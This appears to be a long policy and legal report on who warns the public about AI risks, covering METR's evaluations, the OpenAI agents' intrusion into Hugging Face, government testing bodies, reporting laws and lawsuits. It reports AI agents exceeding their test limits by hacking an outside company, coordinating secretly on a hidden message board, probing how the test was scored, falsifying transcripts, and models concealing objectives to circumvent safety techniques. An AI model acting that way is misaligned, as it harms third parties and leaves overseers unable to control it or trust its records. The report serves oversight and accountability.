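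METR published its first major report under these terms on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the first of the two dangers Amodei had named in September. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

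That reason is plausible, because if AI-driven research is dangerous, publishing a guide to it could put the public at risk. But readers have to trust METR on much of its reasoning. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and outsiders would find it hard to judge which was right.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. It did so at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This helps protect readers, who can at least tell which conclusions have published evidence behind them. Evaluators with deeper access will probably face redactions more often, since they see more that a company wants to keep secret.

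### Who pays them, and who can send them away?

METR relies on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to their models. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture seems to fit that standard less well, because in December 2025 it announced a large partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude.

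An evaluator's independence depends on more than its funding. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

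The last objection seems the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor for being too critical. An evaluator that depends on the company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company doesn't pay it. METR's note about the redactions shows that it will publish things that make Anthropic look secretive, but not what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop training its next model.

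In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that legislation on advanced AI should include embedded evaluators. A legal right of access would answer much of Gyges's objection if the company could not choose which evaluators to admit. In the meantime, companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Who told the public about the Hugging Face intrusion?

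The July 2026 intrusion gave companies and evaluators a real event to disclose. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models, including one available only to its own researchers, without the safeguards it applies to its products. Agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated and broke into Hugging Face's systems over several days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know they were doing this.

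In its technical report, OpenAI says that on 20 July it connected the agents' activity to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face. It told the public the next day, and the details came out over the following five weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | The agents had coordinated on a secret message board |
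| 26 August | OpenAI, in 37 pages | What happened before, during and after the attack |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, in 91 pages | How the agents cooperated and what seemed to motivate them |

OpenAI made its first announcement quickly, but it could hardly have kept the matter secret once it had told the victim. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Because all these cases involved outsiders, they are weak evidence that a company would be as open about a dangerous failure confined to its own computers.

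The public did not learn the most worrying detail, that the agents had secretly worked together, until 15 days after the first announcement. OpenAI may have needed that time to work out what had happened. No outside body had both the evidence and the freedom to publish it sooner.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved too limited. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says nobody paid them for the work.

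The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. This made the public discussion more precise, because the remedies for agents trying to understand a scoring system differ from those for agents trying to escape or harm people. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified material, so even someone with full access to the agents' records could not assume they were accurate.

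Amodei linked to the report 17 days later, when he described the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective". His forecast of what a future swarm might do was his own, but readers could check his account of the existing swarm against evidence from people who worked for neither him nor OpenAI.

The independent investigators could explain what the agents had done, but not how OpenAI's staff discovered the attack or whether they should have noticed it sooner. Fortune reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, while Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end a week before OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own report about its staff's response.

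## Which governments and international bodies can issue AI warnings?

A government could independently check a company's account of an incident such as the Hugging Face intrusion. But as of early December 2026, most official bodies that test advanced AI need the company's permission to see an unreleased model, and some that get access have no duty to tell the public what they find.

| Body | Legal basis | Access to models | Publication | Public warnings so far |
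|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI | Commerce Department decision | By agreement with companies | Publishes some results | About a Chinese developer's models |
| US: National Security Agency | Executive order | Voluntary, up to 30 days early | Classified benchmarks | None known about a named model |
| US: Commerce Department | Export-control law | Needs none to issue an order | Did not publish its June order | None, only the order |
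| UK: AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | By agreement with companies | Publishes regularly | Yes |
| UK: National Cyber Security Centre | Part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Uses the institute's results | Publishes regularly | Several in 2026 |
| EU: scientific panel | AI Act | Through the European Commission | Sends alerts to officials | None known |
| China: cyberspace administration and ministries | Cybersecurity Law | Assessment before public release | Issues official warnings | About ordinary security flaws |
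| International AI Safety Report | Agreement at a 2023 summit | Mainly published evidence | Yearly, with updates | Assessments only |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Existing research | Yearly | Assessments only |

### What American agencies tell the public

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department, which created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their major models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of one model from each company.

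CAISI's clearest public warning was about DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor of American AI companies. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The finding is useful to anyone considering DeepSeek, but CAISI's parent department also promotes American exports, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Warnings that support the government's trade policy need more outside checking than other warnings.

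On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave the leading role in cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. Under the order, several departments develop classified benchmarks for AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

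Under the order, companies can choose to let government agencies use a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. Those partners could get the model well before the public does, so the period is not necessarily the 30 days before publication that Breaking Defense (2026) described.

Breaking Defense also reported that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. That seems true of the label, since the director can designate a model even if its developer objects. But under the order, the label has no mandatory consequences, and the order expressly does not authorise any licensing requirement.

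Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order creates no duty to tell the public. There is a decent reason to keep the benchmarks secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. But the NSA could still announce that a model had crossed its threshold without revealing how it tested the model. The scheme also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone engineer a biological virus.

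Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took much stronger action under a different law. On 12 June it told Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied even to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. It had released Fable widely only that week.

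The public heard about the order from Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government had not disclosed the order itself when lawyers analysed it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic said that the order cited "national security authorities" and, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, that it disagreed with the government's handling of the matter.

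The public often learns of export controls from the companies they affect. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, and it does not normally publish such letters. In 2022 the chip maker Nvidia revealed new limits on its sales to China in a filing to investors.

The order therefore alarmed people without warning them of anything specific. Customers who lost access that night could not tell whether officials had discovered a new danger in the models, which would have been a reason to check their own defences, or mainly wanted to keep foreign rivals from using them. Even the professional advice that followed was about compliance. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI companies to consider whether they needed controls on their users' nationality. The restriction on Fable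 evidently did not last, because Anthropic made a later version generally available in November.

### How Britain reported on GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes much more. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years. It also publishes results for named models. In spring 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no statutory independence from ministers, and it relies on companies to let it test models before release.

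The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) most alarming result so far came on 1 December 2026. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it expected to challenge AI models for some time. In earlier simulations, testers had planted a weakness for the model to find, but they did not do so in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

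GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. That is a fairly strong result for such a small sample, because a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. But all the runs took place on one network, so they give little idea of how often the model would succeed on others.

The conditions matter a great deal to what the public should conclude. The institute's summary, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the product that customers use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the other limits:

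- Nobody was defending the network, although it had automatic security controls.
- It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users.
- A setup mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than the testers intended, though no login credentials.

Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' abilities, since more time or better instructions could only improve their results. Readers could easily take it to describe the danger to a real company too, but that would be misleading, because the lack of defenders and the head start made the task easier.

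*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical successful run as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run. Several outlets also compared the five-hour attack with the five months UK AISI had spent on the network, but as Thesis9 points out, that compares the time needed to pass the test with the time needed to build it.

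The institute gave no probability of a serious attack, and it endorsed OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models instead of giving its own severity rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify for that rating if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy test fits this closely, so the endorsement is reasonable. But a government that uses a company's scale depends on the company not to change it. Other companies also use different scales, so the public could not use the "Critical" label to compare these models with a rival's.

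The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Constantin. OpenAI launched the model and rated it "Critical" on 17 November. The government's independent confirmation became public on 30 November, when the prime minister's office published a letter from the institute to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (AI Security Institute, 2026). The full report followed the next day.

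A two-week delay would make most earthquake warnings worthless. It is less harmful for AI warnings because a dangerous ability in a model does not fade, and may spread as developers of freely downloadable models catch up. But companies that wanted to strengthen their defences before the launch could not do so.

### Turning a test result into advice

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing arm of Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its advice, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as the UK AISI report. AISI described the hazard, and the NCSC judged what it meant for real organisations and told them what to do. Jordan's commission wanted a similar division of labour for earthquakes.

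*OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* (Chen, 2026) summarises advice from Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer. He thought the newest models could, and quite probably would, break into some British organisations' networks, given the standard of security the NCSC usually sees. He told organisations to redo any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier, disconnect systems that do not need the internet, and fix known flaws within hours. He said these familiar measures had become newly urgent.

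The NCSC also expected freely downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove, to have similar abilities in 2027, because they usually trail the best models by four to six months. Counting from the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, that would happen between mid-March and mid-May. This forecast is easier to check than nearly all official statements about AI, because UK AISI could run the best downloadable model on Zero Energy next spring.

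Most of the NCSC's earlier warnings were vaguer. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said Britain faced a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents soon. Nobody can score the accuracy of that warning without knowing how many incidents would count or how likely a "real prospect" is. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) at least gives a deadline, warning of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

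The predicted rise in attacks was slow to appear. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but that in September experts had not yet seen a comparable increase in attacks. Officials said much the same in November. By early December, AI-assisted attacks had targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to Geo News. These three incidents show that the danger is real, but they are too few to show whether attacks are increasing.

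In October, the UK's Cabinet Office, AISI and NCSC jointly issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They have no monopoly on warnings, so a university or security company can publish its own tests and disagree. UK AISI has repeatedly had to raise its own forecasts this year, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027.

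### The European Union's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts issue formal alerts about dangerous models, but the alerts go to officials, not the public. Article 68 sets up the panel, for which the European Commission sought 60 members in 2025. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the Act's most closely supervised category.

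The steps after that are:

1. The panel explains its reasons in writing, describes the facts and names a point of contact at the company.
2. The AI Office informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission decides whether to investigate.
3. The Commission can demand documents from the company. If these are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, including members of the panel.
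4. If the Commission finds a serious and well-supported concern, it can ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026, so an alert from the panel can lead to access that a company is legally required to provide. UK AISI and CAISI lack this route to access. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information it needs for its work.

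"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which suits a danger that nobody can measure well. But the risk must be "concrete" and "identifiable", and the alert must concern a particular model, so Amodei's fear that AI research as a whole is accelerating beyond human control would probably not qualify. It is less clear whether the panel could send an alert about a model that a company uses only internally, since the Act mainly regulates models on the European market. One of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, was available only to OpenAI's researchers.

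There seems to be no public record of a qualified alert as of early December 2026. That is only weak evidence that the panel has never sent one, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts and the panel's members have a duty of confidentiality. An alert might become visible indirectly if it led the Commission to add a model to its published list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, although readers would not necessarily learn why the model was added.

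The confidentiality is defensible at the first stage, when a false suspicion could badly damage a company, but harder to defend after the Commission has decided to do nothing. The Act sets no deadline for that decision and does not require the Commission to explain it publicly, so outsiders could not tell a careful rejection from neglect. California's earthquake council, despite its delays, leaves a record that others can criticise.

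### China's plans for early warning

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should build systems to monitor AI technology, warn of its risks early and respond to emergencies. The national emergency plan published two months earlier already listed AI security risks among the dangers officials must prepare for. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 committed the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

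These texts do not specify who would announce an AI emergency or what would trigger the announcement. The most likely candidate is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, because the Cybersecurity Law makes it responsible for the unified release of cybersecurity warnings. A 2017 plan for cyber incidents grades these warnings blue, yellow, orange or red by the urgency of the danger and the harm it might do, but does not assign probabilities to the colours.

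Chinese officials have better legal access to models than American or British officials. Companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of that process concerns political content, so officials may learn little from it about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

China's government has used its power to warn about AI, though the dangers were modest. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. Martin notes that China's top intelligence official has also voiced concern about what advanced AI could do in cyber conflict.

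China does not appear to ban private AI warnings the way it bans private earthquake predictions. But rules from 2021 generally forbid publishing details of a software flaw before the maker has fixed it, and anyone who publishes information about cyberattacks must follow state regulations. A Chinese laboratory with the same findings as UK AISI probably could not release a comparable report without official approval.

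### Scientific panels and urgent warnings

The International AI Safety Report originated at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England and is not based on a treaty. Countries and international organisations nominate its advisory panel, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the independent writers. They synthesise existing evidence and have no right to inspect companies' models. The full report appears about once a year.

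That schedule proved too slow, so the team issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025. It can therefore publish between full reports when the evidence changes, but each update takes weeks to write and review, and the team has no procedure for deciding that a discovery calls for an immediate announcement. It also makes no policy recommendations, so its warnings would leave out the advice people need most in an emergency.

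The United Nations has a separate panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's main task is to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, which would make it awkward for the panel to comment on a cyberattack by a state.

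The resolution does not provide for an urgent warning. The co-chairs could still hold a press conference, but they would have no agreed threshold to justify it and no test results of their own. The asteroid network had an agreed threshold and its own data when the estimated risk from 2024 YR4 passed 1%.

The fastest international warning of 2026 came in June from Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance said AI would transform both cyberattack and cyber defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, according to Martin. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20, has expressed similar concerns.

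Intelligence agencies can warn quickly because they already share secret evidence and do not need dozens of governments to agree on a text. But outsiders cannot examine that evidence, and countries outside the alliance may suspect its motives. Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. China and the United States are both members, but neither has yet agreed to let an international body inspect its companies' unreleased models.

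## What legal risks come with warning, or failing to warn, about AI?

Most governments cannot make a company show them an unreleased model, but courts and regulators can later punish the company for what it told the public or left out. The reporting duties and most of the free-speech rules described here are settled law. The lawsuits over dangerous AI are recent, and none seems to have reached a judgment.

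### Duties to report an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a person is hurt or dies as a result;
- one of the catastrophes the law defines actually causes harm;
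- the developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or dies;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, and no one seems to have estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion, so only the last heading could have required OpenAI to report it. The agents did coordinate secretly, but OpenAI could argue that they were trying to learn how the test was scored, not to defeat its monitoring. The law may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the best-known loss of control so far.

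New York and the European Union have their own rules.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened | "Without undue delay" |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
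| Who gets the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU duty applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk and covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The Act has separate incident rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

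In both American states, the reporting period starts only when the developer notices an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets a later deadline. It is unclear who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion first. OpenAI says it informed Hugging Face, but California's attorney general says OpenAI found out from Hugging Face. Both could be true if Hugging Face reported an unknown intruder and OpenAI then recognised its own agents.

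Neither state requires a developer to tell the public about an incident. Even the 24-hour report goes to the police or another public authority. Developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, but not for models they use only internally.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share sale documents, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, which is 131,000 times that amount. Developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents too, but SB 53 sets no fine for them.

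The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's wording. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. President Trump has opposed state AI laws, but another law firm, Kilpatrick, explained in *From Transparency to Oversight* that his executive order on the subject cannot override them by itself. The firm advised companies to assume that both states' requirements stand.

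### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but that in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators full details.

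In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. Those reports are fair evidence about OpenAI's conduct after the attack, but they don't answer the claim that its earlier assurances were misleading.

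Bonta is asking for a court order, repayment of money people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a judge counted each of a million misled users as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. Judges have wide discretion over the count and the amount, but ordinary consumer law could cost a company far more than SB 53 could.

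The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend public nuisance law to a maker of opioid painkillers. Bonta has to persuade a court that unsafe testing endangers the public as lead paint does, even though most of the harm he fears has not happened.

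He calls the attack foreseeable, partly because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI could respond by citing a background paper from the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) called the risks of the most advanced models "speculative and remote", though possibly catastrophic. This would be a weak defence, because the committee wrote that 14 months before the attack and had not seen OpenAI's test results.

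### Who has a duty to warn?

American product law also makes manufacturers liable for failing to warn. Under *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, a manufacturer in California must warn of a risk that scientists knew or could have known about when it sold the product. The injured person must also show that the missing warning contributed to the harm.

This doctrine does not fit the Hugging Face intrusion well, because OpenAI had not sold the experimental model and Hugging Face was a bystander. It fits better when a chatbot harms its user. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a failure-to-warn claim proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled, so no appeals court decided whether a chatbot counts as a product.

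Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is now testing similar ideas. In June 2026 he sued OpenAI and Altman personally. He accuses them of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The claims include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation under the state's consumer law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

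People who merely know about a danger usually have no duty to warn strangers. The best-known exception in California comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), which requires a psychotherapist to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. An outside evaluator who found a dangerous ability in a model and said nothing would probably not be liable unless a contract or statute required a report. For an adviser, as for the scientists at L'Aquila, the legally safest course is often to leave the public statement to someone else.

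### False reassurances and exaggerated warnings

SB 53 forbids a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A careless official who believed his own reassurance, as De Bernardinis may have done, would meet the good-faith requirement but not the reasonableness requirement. New York's rule is almost identical.

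The rule covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance. But prosecutors can hardly prove that a 2% estimate of catastrophe is false when experts' estimates range from 0% to 100%. They could more easily prove that a company published an estimate of 2% when its staff had concluded the risk was 20%. The rule is therefore most useful against insincere statements, and a court would need the company's internal documents to identify them. It binds only developers, not evaluators, politicians or former employees.

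The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against any company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove intent. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in October 2026. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported later that month that the agency also wanted testimony. At that point, the agency had not accused either company of breaking the law.

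Securities law is stricter once a company sells shares to the public. If the registration statement contains a materially false statement when it takes effect, or omits a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading, investors can sue the company without proving intent to deceive. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude, which is close to the reasoning behind the cost-loss rule. A company therefore can't safely omit a danger just because it is unlikely. For example, a 0.1% chance of an accident that would destroy a $1 trillion company is an expected loss of $1 billion.

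Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Ortutay (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. The company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026) reported that the company also said its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

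Nolan thought these might be the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was downplaying the danger "quite a lot". Both can be right, because the language is extraordinary for a prospectus but milder than what Amodei says elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

An investor might argue that "could" understates a danger the chief executive considers so likely. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), a sincere opinion can still mislead if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. The investor would probably lose, since Amodei's figure is public. A company faces a more realistic risk if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let a case of that kind proceed against Google's parent company, which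 had discovered a security flaw but not disclosed it.

### Warnings that become evidence

A company's warnings can also help the people who sue it. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups asked a California court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

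The plaintiffs also quote Amodei's 25% estimate, but they describe it as the chance that the future goes "really, really badly", which covers much more than the destruction of humanity in Nolan's account. A loosely defined forecast can confuse the public and also cause its author trouble in court.

Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they show that they lost money or property, which these groups may have trouble doing. A 2023 ruling by California's supreme court helps them, because it lets an organisation qualify by diverting its own resources to fight the harm. If they win, company lawyers will have a strong reason to advise executives against speaking frankly. Staying silent would also be risky, because plaintiffs can demand internal emails and use them to show what the company knew.

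### What can employees disclose?

An employee who publishes confidential test results can be sued for breach of contract or for revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But building a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal, so this protection may not cover an employee who reports one.

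SB 53 protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. A developer may not retaliate against these employees or use a contract to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also accept anonymous internal reports and update the sender every month.

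The protection has two big gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who discovers a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to journalists or the public. Coxon's post about Anthropic would not have qualified, even with much stronger evidence.

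An early version of New York's bill would have stopped companies from firing employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act omits this protection, although the state's general labour law protects employees who report substantial public danger to supervisors or public bodies. European law offers broader protection. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it lets workers go public if the authorities fail to act or if the workers reasonably believe the breach may put the public in imminent danger.

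### Can a company sue its evaluator?

A company that loses sales because of a false claim about its product can sue for disparagement. It usually has to prove the claim false, which is hard when the claim concerns an uncertain risk. In 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, raised the risk of cancer, especially for children. Apple growers sued the broadcaster, CBS, and lost on appeal in 1995. The court held that the lack of human studies did not prove the report false, since the report rested on animal tests.

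By the same reasoning, Anthropic could hardly prove that a 5% estimate of catastrophe was false. But an evaluator who says that a named model gave working instructions for a nerve agent is making a claim a court can check, and faces much greater legal risk if the test was careless.

Even a weak case can be expensive to fight. Suzuki sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* in 1996 over a review that said a Suzuki car rolled over too easily. The case was settled without payment after eight years. METR or a university laboratory might soften its wording rather than risk a similar suit. California and many other states let defendants ask for early dismissal of suits that target speech on public issues, and recover their legal costs if they succeed.

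### Was the call for a slowdown an illegal agreement?

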